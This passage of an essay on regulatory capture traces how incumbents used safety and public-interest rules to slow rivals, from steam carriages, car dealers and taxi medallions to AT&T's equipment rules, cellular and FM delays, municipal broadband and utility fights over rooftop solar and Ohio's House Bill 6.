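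Popular histories often blame railway companies and the owners of horse-drawn coaches for obstructing steam carriages. There is good evidence of hostility to steam carriages in the 1830s, when local trusts ran many main roads and charged tolls. A parliamentary committee reported in 1831 that a steam carriage on the road from Liverpool to Prescot would pay £2 8s, twelve times the toll for a loaded stagecoach. The committee thought steam carriages were safe and wanted the tolls reduced.

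The case is weaker for the 1865 law. Railways had already put most long-distance coaches out of business, so coach owners had little left to protect. The vehicles on the roads were mainly traction engines, which pulled heavy loads and farm machinery at little more than walking pace. They weighed many tons, damaged roads and bridges, and frightened the horses that almost everyone else on the road depended on. Railway owners may have welcomed the law, but Parliament could well have passed something similar even if none of its members had held railway shares.

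The law is best known for the harm it did to the car, which did not exist when Parliament passed it. Carl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, and for the next ten years Britain regulated light cars under rules designed for traction engines. French and German companies took the lead in that decade. It is hard to say how much of Britain's delay was due to the law, because the country also had an excellent railway network and less need for cars.

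The barrier ended in 1896, when Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and let them travel at up to 14 miles per hour. Harry Lawson, a promoter who campaigned for the change, was buying up motor patents in the hope of controlling the new British industry, which shows that people who campaign to remove one barrier may be planning to create another.

### Car dealers and Tesla

American car dealers originally sought protection from manufacturers. In the Depression and after the Second World War, manufacturers forced dealers to take cars they couldn't sell by threatening to cancel their franchises. States began to restrict this pressure in the 1930s, and in 1956 Congress gave dealers a right to sue manufacturers. Many states also barred manufacturers from opening their own showrooms, because they could undercut dealers who had invested in selling their cars.

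Dealers then used these laws against Tesla, which had no franchised dealers to undercut. Their associations argued that independent dealers compete with one another on price and give customers a local advocate in disputes with the manufacturer over repairs and recalls. Customers may reasonably prefer a dealer for those reasons, but that is a weak case for banning direct sales. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission made much the same point when they urged states to let customers choose.

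In 2009, Gerald Bodisch, an economist at the Justice Department, cited a 2000 forecast by Goldman Sachs analysts that building cars to order and selling them directly could save 8.6 percent, or $2,225 on a $26,000 car. Part of the saving would come from keeping fewer unsold cars in stock, which dealers could also do, and a manufacturer might not pass all of it on to buyers.

Only some states have eased their restrictions on direct sales. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 2014 that dealers had no standing to sue a manufacturer with which they had no franchise. Michigan tightened its ban the same year, then agreed in a 2020 settlement that Tesla could deliver cars to residents if the sale formally took place in another state. The laws hindered Tesla but did not stop it. Buyers could order online, and in 2023 its Model Y was the best-selling car in the world.

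Some of the compromises also protected Tesla. Dealers had wanted to keep the exception small, and in 2014 Ohio let the company keep three stores but barred other manufacturers from selling directly. This gave Tesla an advantage over newer makers of electric vehicles such as Rivian, which sued the state over the restriction in August 2025.

### Taxis and ride-hailing

Many American cities limited the number of taxis during the Depression, when unemployed men were driving cabs for very little money. New York's 1937 law was supposed to reduce congestion and reckless competition. It also made the permits, known as medallions, so valuable that one sold for more than $1 million in 2014. A 5 percent return on $1 million is $50,000 a year, and most of that would have come from the city's refusal to allow more taxis.

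Uber began in San Francisco in 2011 with expensive black cars and added ordinary drivers in 2013, around the same time as its rival Lyft. Taxi owners and drivers asked regulators to treat these cars as taxis. *The Governance of Risks in Ridesharing* (2018) reports that Singapore's regulators left ride-hailing alone until late 2014, by which time taxi drivers had started to see it as competition and were asking for taxi rules to cover private cars. The complaint was partly fair. Critics said, with "much justification" according to The Saturday Evening Post, that ride-hailing companies were cutting corners on insurance, safety and tax.

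The ride-hailing companies won in most of the United States anyway. By the start of 2019, 36 percent of American adults had used ride-hailing, according to *Ride-hailing Impacts on Transit Ridership* (2020). New York taxi medallions were selling for less than $200,000 by 2018, a disaster for drivers who had borrowed to buy them. The city stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licenses that August, but the apps already had about 80,000 cars there.

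Uber and Lyft differed from the jitneys more in organization than in popularity, since jitneys were also popular and spread even faster. Jitney drivers were thousands of separate people, many working part-time, so they faced the same free-rider problem as consumers. Uber and Lyft had billions of dollars from investors and could hire lobbyists in every state capital. They could also insure all their drivers at once as an ordinary business expense, whereas each jitney driver had to find a guarantor alone and could be ruined by the requirement.

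Ride-hailing companies could also appeal to a higher level of government. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, chose to keep a rule requiring drivers to be fingerprinted, and Uber and Lyft left the city. A year later the state legislature overrode the rule, and both companies returned. Jitney drivers, by contrast, fought city by city against streetcar companies that helped pay for the streets.

The rules that had protected taxi owners also put them at a disadvantage. *Shifting Mobility Behaviors in Unprecedented Times* (2021) describes how taxis had fixed fares and stricter rules, while ride-hailing companies could attract more drivers by raising prices when demand was high. A limit on the number of taxis had also left many people waiting for one, and those people were Uber's first customers.

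In 2013 California regulated ride-hailing without banning it, by creating a new category of license that required insurance and criminal background checks but set no limit on the number of cars. Most other states later adopted similar rules. These rules addressed many of the public's safety concerns but gave taxi owners almost none of the protection they had wanted.

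## Telecommunications: how AT&T used network safety against rival equipment and services

Truckers could escape a state's rules by crossing its border, and Tesla could sell its cars online, but a company that made telephones in the 1950s had no such escape because its customers had to connect them to AT&T's network. AT&T ran all long-distance service in the United States, and local service in areas with more than 80 percent of the country's telephones. It also had a monopoly on the telephones themselves, which it defended for decades by arguing that other companies' equipment might harm the network. We know more about this argument than about most of the claims railways or streetcar companies made, because engineers tested it and a lawsuit revealed what AT&T's own managers thought of it.

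AT&T had welcomed regulation early on. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, says the company pressed for state regulation to end competition among telephone companies, and that other groups supported such laws too.

### Hush-A-Phone

AT&T's tariffs, the lists of prices and conditions it filed with regulators, forbade customers to attach anything the company had not supplied. AT&T could cut off anyone who did. State regulators approved this policy, and so did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over interstate telephone regulation in 1934.

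The policy had a plausible purpose. A badly made telephone can send a dangerous voltage down the line and shock a repair worker. A signal that is too strong can leak into other people's calls, and faulty dialing signals can cause wrong numbers and incorrect bills.

The Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker, could do none of these things. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. Telephone companies told shops and customers that the tariff prohibited it, and some distributors stopped selling it. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948. The commission heard the final arguments in November 1951, then took another four years to reject the complaint.

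The FCC agreed that the Hush-A-Phone cup did no physical damage. AT&T's only claim of that kind was that the clumsy device might leave a telephone off the hook, which the commission called "largely conjectural." But a speaker who pressed the cup to the face for full privacy could sound up to 13 decibels quieter, about a twentieth of the power. According to the online History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued that anyone in the country might receive a "lousy telephone call" from a Hush-A-Phone user and that this was harm. The FCC accepted that the cup injured the telephone service.

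The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the decision within a year, in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). AT&T had conceded that customers could get the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and the court saw no reason to forbid a device that did the same job and left the hand free. It held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental." The court also pointed out that slow regulation suited AT&T, because the company could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while rivals had to wait for the FCC's permission.

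### Carterfone

The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T's revised tariff of 1957 still banned devices that needed a direct electrical connection or linked the telephone network to another system, and this covered most useful equipment.

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It let someone on an oil rig talk by two-way radio to someone on an ordinary telephone. An operator placed a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, which passed the conversation to and from the radio without a wire connecting the two systems. AT&T did not sell such a product but threatened to suspend service on lines that used one, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

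Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the technical question to the FCC, which had by then become more skeptical. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, according to the economic historian Peter Temin. The commission's hearing examiner found one trivial incident among the several thousand Carterfones sold.

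AT&T's best argument applied even if the Carterfone was harmless. The company was responsible for making the whole system work, and it said it could not do this without controlling every part. If customers attached outside equipment, it argued, nobody would know whose equipment was to blame when a call failed, and outside manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both points. The commission said AT&T could publish technical standards and revise them as the network changed, and manufacturers would have to keep up. It struck down AT&T's tariff for banning "harmless as well as harmful devices," and held that the tariff had been unlawful from the start.

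### AT&T's protective device

AT&T could have written those standards, but in October 1968 it instead filed a tariff that let customers attach other companies' equipment only through a protective device that AT&T supplied, installed and charged for. Twenty-nine parties responded, and opponents complained that the tariff still discriminated in AT&T's favor. The FCC let the tariff take effect that December but said it had not approved it.

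The device added heavily to the cost of using cheap equipment. According to Litton, a company that sold office telephone systems, it cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T. If AT&T charged $1 a month for a telephone and $1.20 a month for the device, a competitor's customers would pay more than AT&T's even if the competitor gave its telephones away. On large office systems, the charge raised the price without completely shutting out competitors, but Litton said the device also made customers doubt the quality of Litton's products.

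AT&T did not apply its protective-device requirement consistently. Two Atlanta hotels used the same brand of switchboard, made by an outside manufacturer. AT&T required a protective device for the hotel that bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer but not for the one that leased it through AT&T, although leasing rather than buying could not have changed the electrical risk to the network.

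### The evidence of harm

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The Academy's panel of 15 included executives from AT&T and Bell Labs, along with people from Xerox, Univac and other companies outside the telephone industry. Its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. But it did not support AT&T's claim to be the only company that could prevent the harm, because it found that either AT&T's devices or a well-enforced certification program could protect the network. The panel said the choice between the two depended on economic and social questions outside its remit.

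AT&T later told the FCC that private lines with at least one piece of customer-owned equipment had a rate of trouble reports at least 50 percent higher than lines with only telephone-company equipment. For ordinary lines, the difference was more than 25 percent. But a customer may report trouble because a cheap telephone has broken, which does no harm to anyone else. AT&T's other survey was more relevant, because it found that 8.5 percent of customers with their own data transmitters on private lines exceeded the limits on signal power. That is a reason to set and enforce a power limit, though not necessarily one that only AT&T's device could meet.

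State regulators also studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customer-owned equipment and announced in April 1973 that the equipment had clearly reduced the quality of service, according to *History of Computer Communications*. But they had to get their data from AT&T.

The fullest account of the evidence comes from Litton's antitrust lawsuit. According to the Second Circuit's *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), nobody proved at the FCC or at trial that competitors' equipment had actually harmed the network. AT&T replied that such harm was fleeting and that its devices had prevented it. But government agencies and about 1,600 independent telephone companies had connected their equipment without the devices. Those companies employed engineers, so their record doesn't show that a household could safely attach any equipment. Unauthorized equipment is a better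 test, and AT&T admitted in an internal 1972 report that the use of such equipment had grown for years while the company had "not been able to produce evidence of harm to anyone."

Other internal papers were more damaging. Early in 1968, before the Carterfone decision, an AT&T task force described a protective device as "arbitrary and redundant." In 1972 an executive called the device the last hardware barrier between AT&T and unlimited competition. AT&T decided in March 1973 to oppose certification but kept working with the FCC committee developing it because, according to an internal memo, leaving would speed up a decision in favor of certification. The jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith and awarded Litton $92 million, which antitrust law tripled to about $277 million.

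The appeals court had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to Litton, and AT&T had some respectable reasons for its position. Its staff worried that a monopoly that wrote and enforced standards for its competitors would itself face antitrust suits. An AI developer that tested its rivals' models would have a similar conflict of interest. Some Litton officials had also bribed customers, and the courts denied the company more than $10 million in legal fees because its lawyers had concealed evidence about payments to obtain business. Even so, AT&T's papers come closer than most historical records to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, because they connect the company's intentions to a rule that the FCC left in place.

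AT&T also argued that the Constitution protected its dealings with the FCC. In a 1961 case about the railroads' deceptive publicity campaign against truckers, the Supreme Court had held that companies may seek laws that hurt their competitors without violating antitrust law. Two of the three judges in Litton's case found that AT&T had itself chosen to require the protective device and had only filed the terms with the FCC. All three agreed that the constitutional protection does not cover a company that uses an official process merely to cause delay. AT&T might have been safe from Litton's lawsuit if it had persuaded Congress to require the device.

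### The registration program

In November 1975 the FCC replaced AT&T's judgment with a published standard. A manufacturer could register a telephone model by showing that it met technical limits, and customers could then attach it without a protective device. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same limits. Manufacturers who found registration too burdensome could still sell equipment for use with AT&T's protective device.

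The telephone companies sued, and so did state regulators, who wanted to protect a subsidy. They set the prices businesses paid for switchboards and extension telephones above cost and used the extra money to keep basic home service cheap. Competition threatened that subsidy even if AT&T's motives were entirely selfish. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit said states could raise the same money through charges that faced no competition. It saw the suit as an attempt to preserve the telephone companies' "private lawmaking authority over independent manufacturers." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1977. By April 1978 the program fully covered office systems too, ten years after the Carterfone decision and almost 30 after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

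The FCC had to rely heavily on the companies it was regulating, because few people elsewhere knew how equipment affected the network. Its first rules drew largely on the telephone companies' internal standards. The companies also suggested ways to simplify registration, which they estimated saved $250 million. Yet the registration program opened the market. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) explains that the main obligation fell on the telephone companies, which had to connect any equipment that met the standard. The rules covered only four harms: electrical danger to workers, damage to the companies' equipment, billing errors and worse service for other customers. They did not cover the quality of the customer's own calls, so AT&T could no longer object to equipment because it might cause a "lousy telephone call."

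Prices fell, and customers gained a wide choice of telephones, answering machines and modems. But the FCC found that its detailed rules could not always keep up with technology, and makers of some new equipment, including early DSL modems for fast internet access, needed waivers. The FCC proposed handing the technical standards and most of the testing to private bodies, with appeals to the commission. Companies on all sides told the FCC that the network still needed protection and that few of the technical requirements were unnecessary.

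### MCI and the breakup of AT&T

Regulators, judges and antitrust lawyers ended AT&T's long-distance monopoly. Racster, Wong and Guldmann (1984) credit three FCC decisions in particular. In 1959 the FCC let large companies build microwave radio links for their own use. In 1969 it allowed a start-up called MCI to sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis, six years after MCI had applied. In 1971 it opened that business to other companies.

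AT&T objected that MCI would take only the busiest, most profitable routes and leave AT&T to serve small towns. Streetcar companies had made the same complaint about jitneys. The objection had some merit because AT&T charged similar prices on busy and quiet routes, although the costs of serving them differed. But MCI depended on AT&T's local lines to reach its customers, and AT&T was slow to provide the connections.

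In the mid-1970s MCI began selling Execunet, which let a customer dial a local number and then call almost any telephone in another city that MCI served. This was ordinary long-distance service, and the FCC twice ordered MCI to stop selling it. In 1977, in *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit overturned the orders because the FCC had assumed, but never determined, that a monopoly on ordinary long-distance calls served the public.

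The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1974. According to the *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, it argued that local lines were a natural monopoly, too expensive for a rival to duplicate, and that every long-distance company depended on them. A company that owned those lines and also sold long-distance calls and equipment would always have reason to favor itself. After the government presented its evidence, AT&T asked Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to dismiss the case. Greene refused in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1981), finding strong evidence of antitrust violations over many years. AT&T settled four months later. On January 1, 1984, it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies.

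AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to little more than half by the mid-1990s. Prices also fell sharply, but economists disagree about how much of the drop was due to competition, because the FCC also cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to use local lines.

The courts' advantage over the FCC was that a single company could force a decision. Hush-A-Phone's makers could appeal once the FCC ruled against them, and MCI could challenge an assumption the FCC had never examined. But courts were not always faster. The appeals court ruled for Hush-A-Phone in less than a year, while the antitrust case took more than seven years to settle, and the FCC itself allowed the Carterfone.

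### The delay of cellular telephones

Engineers at Bell Labs proposed cellular telephony in 1947. Mobile telephones at the time shared a few radio channels, and each call took up a channel across an entire city, so only a handful of people could talk at once. The engineers suggested dividing the city into small areas, or cells, each with a low-power transmitter, so that cells far enough apart could use the same channel for different calls. A city with 120 channels could carry 120 calls at a time without cells, but 1,200 if it were divided into 70 cells, each using a seventh of the channels.

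Commercial cellular service did not start in the United States until October 1983, but regulation caused only part of the 36-year delay after 1947. A cellular network must find each moving telephone and switch its call from one cell to the next. The computers and electronics to do this cheaply did not exist in 1947 but were becoming practical by about 1970.

AT&T asked for a large block of radio spectrum in the late 1940s and again in 1958. In 1952 the FCC gave the most suitable frequencies to UHF television, and many of the higher channels sat nearly empty for years. In 1968 the commission proposed taking some of those channels back, over the objections of broadcasters. AT&T supported the new technology this time, but it wanted to run the service itself. Motorola, which led the market for two-way radios, opposed giving AT&T control, as did small companies that already offered mobile telephone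 service. These opponents had a commercial interest in the outcome, but their objection to extending AT&T's monopoly was fair.

The FCC first planned to reserve cellular service for telephone companies, then reversed itself in 1975. State regulators and radiotelephone companies challenged its plans in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, which the FCC largely won in 1976. It did not settle on two licenses for each city, one of them for the local telephone company, until 1981. Broadcasters helped keep the spectrum out of use before 1970, but most of the later delay came from the FCC's difficulty deciding who should run the service.

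In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated that the delay in introducing cellular service cost $86 billion, assuming it could have started about ten years earlier. The MIT economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that by 1994 cellular service was worth roughly $25 billion to $50 billion a year to American consumers, beyond what they paid for it. The range depends mainly on how much the most eager customers would have been willing to pay, which nobody could observe directly.

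Ten years is probably an overestimate of the delay. Japan opened its first commercial cellular network in 1979 and the Nordic countries opened theirs in 1981, so the United States was two to four years behind them. Bell Labs had done much of the early work, so the United States might have been first by a wide margin. But a cellular telephone in 1973 would have been bulkier and more expensive than the $4,000 handset Motorola sold a decade later, and few people would have bought one. If service could not have started until 1978, the estimated cost would fall by about half.

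### FM radio

FM radio lost its frequencies soon after it became established. Edwin Armstrong, an engineer at Columbia University, patented a form of FM in 1933 that removed most of the static from radio. The first commercial FM stations opened in 1941. In 1945 the FCC moved FM to higher frequencies, and about 400,000 receivers became useless once broadcasts on the old frequencies ended. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) owned the NBC network of AM stations and was investing heavily in television, so it had reason to welcome both the delay to FM and the vacated frequencies.

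The FCC's stated reason was that sunspots would make distant stations interfere with one another on the old frequencies. Armstrong disputed the forecast, and his supporters pointed out that the commission gave much of the old band to television, which also suffers from interference.

Historians disagree about RCA's role. In his 1956 biography of Armstrong, Lawrence Lessing portrayed him as an inventor destroyed by RCA and a compliant regulator. Hugh Slotten's later work on radio regulation pays more attention to the FCC's engineers, who had to choose frequencies from uncertain forecasts. In *Early FM Radio* (2010), Gary Frost used evidence from Armstrong's lawsuit against RCA to revise the heroic account of Armstrong, and stressed that many other engineers had contributed to FM.

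The move doesn't fully explain FM's slow growth, whatever part RCA played in it. Television drew away audiences and investment after the war, and many owners broadcast their AM programs on FM, which gave listeners little reason to buy an FM receiver. FM grew much faster after the FCC restricted this practice in the 1960s, and it had overtaken AM by the end of the 1970s.

### The 1996 Act and city-owned broadband

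The 1984 breakup left each regional company with a monopoly on local service. Congress tried to end those monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state laws that barred competitors from local service. It also required the established companies to connect their networks to those of rivals, sell rivals service at wholesale prices and lease them individual parts of the network, such as the wire into a customer's home. A new company could then win customers without first building a full network of its own.

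By the end of 2004, competitors served nearly a fifth of local telephone lines. But the established companies repeatedly challenged the leasing rules in court, and the FCC dropped many of the rules after losing. Antitrust law offered competitors less help than it had in the 1980s. Paul, Weiss' *Antitrust and the Telecommunications Act of 1996* describes a split between appeals courts over whether a company that broke the Act's sharing rules could also violate antitrust law. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that breaking those rules did not by itself violate antitrust law, partly because a regulator was already overseeing the companies.

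Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that large companies prevailed. Cable companies entered the telephone business, as Congress had hoped, but mergers put much of the old AT&T back together and left a few companies with most of the cable market. The paper still endorses Congress's focus on control of bottlenecks rather than on particular technologies, and recommends the same approach for AI.

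Some cities responded to weak competition by building their own broadband networks, and cable and telephone companies asked states to stop them. The 1996 Telecommunications Act barred states from excluding "any entity" from telecommunications, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that this phrase did not cover a state's own towns. After Wilson, North Carolina, opened a fiber network in 2008, its competitor Time Warner Cable lobbied for a 2011 state law that restricted where city networks could operate, how they could borrow and what they could charge. In 2015 the FCC tried to override that law and a similar one in Tennessee, but an appeals court ruled the next year that the agency lacked the power to do so.

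About 16 states still restricted municipal broadband in some way after Colorado repealed its law in 2023 and Minnesota followed in 2024. In a 2020 comparison of states, the economists Brian Whitacre and Roberto Gallardo found that such restrictions were associated with broadband availability that was about 3 percentage points lower. States that restrict cities may differ in other ways, so the laws may not explain the whole gap.

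City fiber projects do put taxpayers at risk. Christopher Yoo and Timothy Pfenninger of the University of Pennsylvania examined 20 of them in 2017 and found that 11 were losing cash and only two were on course to earn back their costs within the network's useful life. A state could reasonably respond by requiring a vote before a city borrows, or an independent review of its business plan. The risk to taxpayers makes it harder to justify a ban on serving customers outside the city limits, because those customers can help pay off the debt. When North Carolina's ban came back into force in 2016, Wilson faced having to disconnect Pinetops, a small neighboring town which it had just connected. The legislature let the service continue, but only until a private company offered fiber there.

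## Energy: how utilities and fuel suppliers have slowed rivals

Electric utilities, like telephone companies, own a network that their rivals need. Regulators also let them earn a profit on what they build, which gives them an unusual reason to dislike a cheaper substitute.

### How a utility makes money

In most of the United States one company delivers the electricity in each area, and a state commission sets its prices. The usual formula is:

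allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)

The utility charges customers what it spends on fuel and wages, without a markup. Its shareholders profit from a return on the money they invest, at a rate the commission sets. When FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities asked for a 10.8 percent return on shareholders' money, the commission allowed 9.63 percent, Utility Dive reported. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that if the allowed return exceeds the cost of raising money, the company gains by building more than its customers need.

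An invented example shows why customers' rooftop solar panels threaten utilities. Suppose a utility serves 100,000 households that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. It has invested $500 million and is allowed to earn 10 percent a year on that, or $50 million. Wire maintenance and other fixed costs add $50 million a year. Fuel costs 5 cents per kWh, or another $50 million. To collect the total of $150 million, the utility charges 15 cents per kWh.

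Now 10,000 households install panels that each produce 6,000 kWh a year, and the utility must credit that power at the full 15 cents per kWh. Each household saves $900 a year. The utility saves only $300 on fuel, so it loses $600 per household, or $6 million. Its annual profit drops from $50 million to $44 million and stays there until the commission next reviews its prices.

The long-term threat is larger, because if rooftop panels make a planned $100 million power plant unnecessary, shareholders lose the $10 million a year they would have earned on it. A utility does earn the usual return on a solar farm it builds itself, so utilities often oppose rooftop solar while building their own solar farms. Florida Power & Light, for example, has built more solar than almost any other American utility, but the Miami Herald reported that in 2021 one of its lobbyists gave a state senator a draft bill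 to cut the credits for rooftop solar. The legislature passed a version of the bill, which Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed in 2022.

### The 1978 law that let in independent producers

Until the late 1970s, a utility could usually refuse to buy power from other producers. A paper mill with electricity to spare had no other customer, because the utility owned the wires. During the energy crisis, Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which made utilities buy from small renewable plants and from factories that generated electricity along with useful heat. Federal rules set the price at the utility's "avoided cost", what it would otherwise have spent to make or buy the same power.

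Opponents of PURPA challenged it in the Supreme Court, losing by a single vote in 1982 and losing again in 1983, when the Court upheld the pricing rule. By the early 1990s independent companies were building about half of the country's new generating capacity. The historian Richard Hirsh argues in *Power Loss* (1999) that PURPA did far more than its drafters intended, because it showed that small producers could compete in a business that almost everyone had considered a natural monopoly.

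The utilities had one good complaint. In the mid-1980s California offered producers long contracts at prices based on forecasts that oil would be expensive. Oil prices then collapsed, and customers paid too much for years.

States set the details of PURPA contracts, so utilities could keep fighting the law at the state level. The length of a contract can matter as much as the price, since few banks will finance a solar farm that has guaranteed income for only two years. In 2015 Idaho's commission cut contracts for larger wind and solar projects from 20 years to two, as the state's utilities had asked. Under the same federal law, North Carolina offered 15-year contracts at standard prices, and it soon had more solar power than any state except California.

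In 2020 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission weakened PURPA by letting states stop guaranteeing a fixed price for energy. It also let utilities in competitive markets refuse power from plants larger than 5 megawatts, down from 20. In 2025 the utilities' trade association lost a court case over how to measure the size of a solar plant with a battery.

### Net metering in Nevada and California

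Net metering credits customers for the power they send to the grid, usually at the price they pay for power from it. By 2015 more than 40 states required it in some form.

That December, Nevada's commission approved new rates for the utility NV Energy. Over several years, the credit would fall from about 11 cents per kWh to 2.6 cents, and the fixed monthly charge for solar customers in southern Nevada would rise from $12.75 to $38.51. The commission applied the rates even to people who had already bought panels. SolarCity, then the largest installer in the country, stopped selling in Nevada and cut more than 550 jobs there.

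Applying the change to existing customers was a political mistake because it gave thousands of homeowners a reason to organize. In 2016 the commission restored the old terms for them. In June 2017 the legislature restored net metering for new customers at 95 percent of the retail price, falling in steps to 75 percent as more people installed panels. The dispute has since moved to other charges on the electricity bill. In September 2025 the commission approved a charge for southern Nevada based on a household's highest 15 minutes of use each day, due to start in April 2026. Solar advocates opposed it because panels do little to reduce evening use.

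California's utilities commission voted in December 2022 to replace net metering for new customers but left the old terms open to anyone who applied by April 15, 2023, according to *One Year In* (2024), a summary of research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The change cut the payment for exported power by about 80 percent, pv magazine (2024) reported.

About as many systems were installed in 2023 as in 2022, but 80 percent of the 2023 systems qualified for the old terms, so the steady total doesn't show that the change did no harm. The economist Severin Borenstein of the University of California, Berkeley, described a "gold rush" before the deadline, in a post quoted by Canary Media. Six months after the deadline, a solar trade association reported that new projects had fallen by 77 to 85 percent, according to Canary Media's *California’s rooftop solar policy is killing its rooftop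 solar industry*. The lasting effect was smaller, because many people who would have bought panels in the summer had bought them in the spring.

The early months of 2024 are a better guide to the new credit's effect. California averaged about 8,000 solar installations a month in its worst first quarter in more than a decade, according to E&E News' *California solar market lagging a year after policy shift* (2024). High interest rates also hurt sales, so the new credit doesn't explain the whole decline.

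Customers also became more likely to add a battery, because the new credit varies with the time of day and a household does better by storing its midday power for the evening. The share of new home solar systems with a battery rose from just over 20 percent in October 2023 to more than 50 percent in April 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The added storage helps the grid, which has plenty of solar power at noon and too little after sunset.

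In August 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a lower court had deferred too much to the California Public Utilities Commission when it upheld the new credit for rooftop solar power exported to the grid, and sent the case back. Congress also ended the 30 percent federal tax credit for homeowners who bought panels after 2025, which made it harder for them to recover the cost of their panels given the low payments for exported power.

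### Whether solar owners shift costs to their neighbors

The utilities' best argument is that rooftop solar raises bills for customers who don't have it. In the invented example, the utility still has $100 million in fixed costs and allowed profit after 10,000 households install panels, but it sells only 940 million kWh instead of a billion. At the next review, the commission has to raise the price from 15 to about 15.6 cents per kWh. A household without panels then pays $64 more a year for the same electricity. Solar owners still use the wires every night, and on average they have higher incomes than other customers.

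Borenstein and California's Public Advocates Office, a state body that represents utility customers, both accept this argument. The office estimated that rooftop solar shifted $8.5 billion in costs onto other customers in 2024. Richard McCann, an economist who did his analysis for the solar industry, calculated that solar owners saved other customers about $1.5 billion that year.

McCann and Borenstein disagree mainly about what utilities would have spent without rooftop solar. McCann argues that using your own solar power is like buying an efficient refrigerator, which nobody says shifts costs to other customers. He also says rooftop solar has made some expensive power lines and plants unnecessary. Borenstein replies that most of the utilities' spending would have happened anyway, including the billions that California's utilities have spent on preventing wildfires.

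The size of the shift also depends on how many people have panels. If only 1,000 households in the example installed them, everyone else would pay about $6 a year more. Galen Barbose of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2017 that all the rooftop solar then in the United States raised the average price of electricity by no more than 0.03 cents per kWh. By 2022, California had enough rooftop solar to justify revising its credit. In states with very little, the added cost to other customers was small, so the utilities' concern for them is less convincing.

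A utility commission can recover the cost of the grid without singling out solar customers. In 2024 California's commission approved a fixed charge of about $24 a month for most households, with discounts for poorer ones, and lowered the price per kWh in return. Solar companies dislike this too, because panels save less money when power is cheaper, but it spreads the cost of the wires across everyone who uses them.

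### Weakening a law after it passes

In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied what happened to clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. When a legislature passes a complicated law, nobody can be sure what it will do. Stokes calls this uncertainty the "fog of enactment", and it sometimes leads utilities to accept a law they would otherwise have fought. They learn what the law costs them as officials carry it out. By then most voters are no longer following the issue, and the companies that benefit from the law may still be too small to defend it.

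Utilities can lobby regulators and legislators directly, or put pressure on them through elections, advertising and the courts. Arizona Public Service, the state's largest utility, admitted in 2013 that it had paid for advertisements against net metering through outside groups, after first denying it. Its parent company later disclosed that it had secretly spent $10.7 million on the 2014 elections for the commission that regulates the utility. In 2016 the commission voted to end net metering for new customers.

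Opponents can sometimes slow a rival without changing the law. In 2005 the Texas legislature set a target of 500 megawatts of renewable power from sources other than wind, which would have helped the young solar industry. Large industrial customers objected to the cost, and the state's commission never made the target binding.

Ohio legislators voted almost unanimously in 2008 to require utilities to buy more renewable power and help customers save energy. FirstEnergy, an Akron-based utility, soon began trying to undo the law. In 2014 the legislature froze the requirements for two years. It also amended an unrelated budget bill that year to increase the required distance between wind turbines and neighboring properties, which made most new wind farms impractical.

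Stokes chose states where the fights were fierce, so her cases don't show how often clean-energy laws fail in this way. California, New York and several other states have made their laws much stronger. But her account explains why passing a law may settle very little, and Ohio soon became an extreme example.

### Ohio's House Bill 6

By 2016 a FirstEnergy subsidiary was losing money on two nuclear plants. The company asked the federal government for help and, when that failed, concentrated on Ohio. Larry Householder, a state legislator, wanted to become Speaker of the Ohio House and needed money to elect candidates who would vote for him.

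FirstEnergy admitted in the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) that it and its subsidiary paid more than $59 million between 2017 and March 2020 to Generation Now, a nonprofit that Householder controlled. The company used nonprofits because they did not have to name their donors. In October 2018, a lobbyist slid a $400,000 check across a table to Householder while they discussed help for the plants, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Householder* (2025). Householder became Speaker three months later. FirstEnergy executives then edited drafts of the bill about a dozen times, and a lobbyist carried paper copies back and forth to avoid leaving a trace.

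FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer, just before the governor made him head of the commission that regulates its utilities. The company admitted it wanted official favors in return. Under Randazzo, the commission canceled a 2024 price review that the company had expected to reduce its income.

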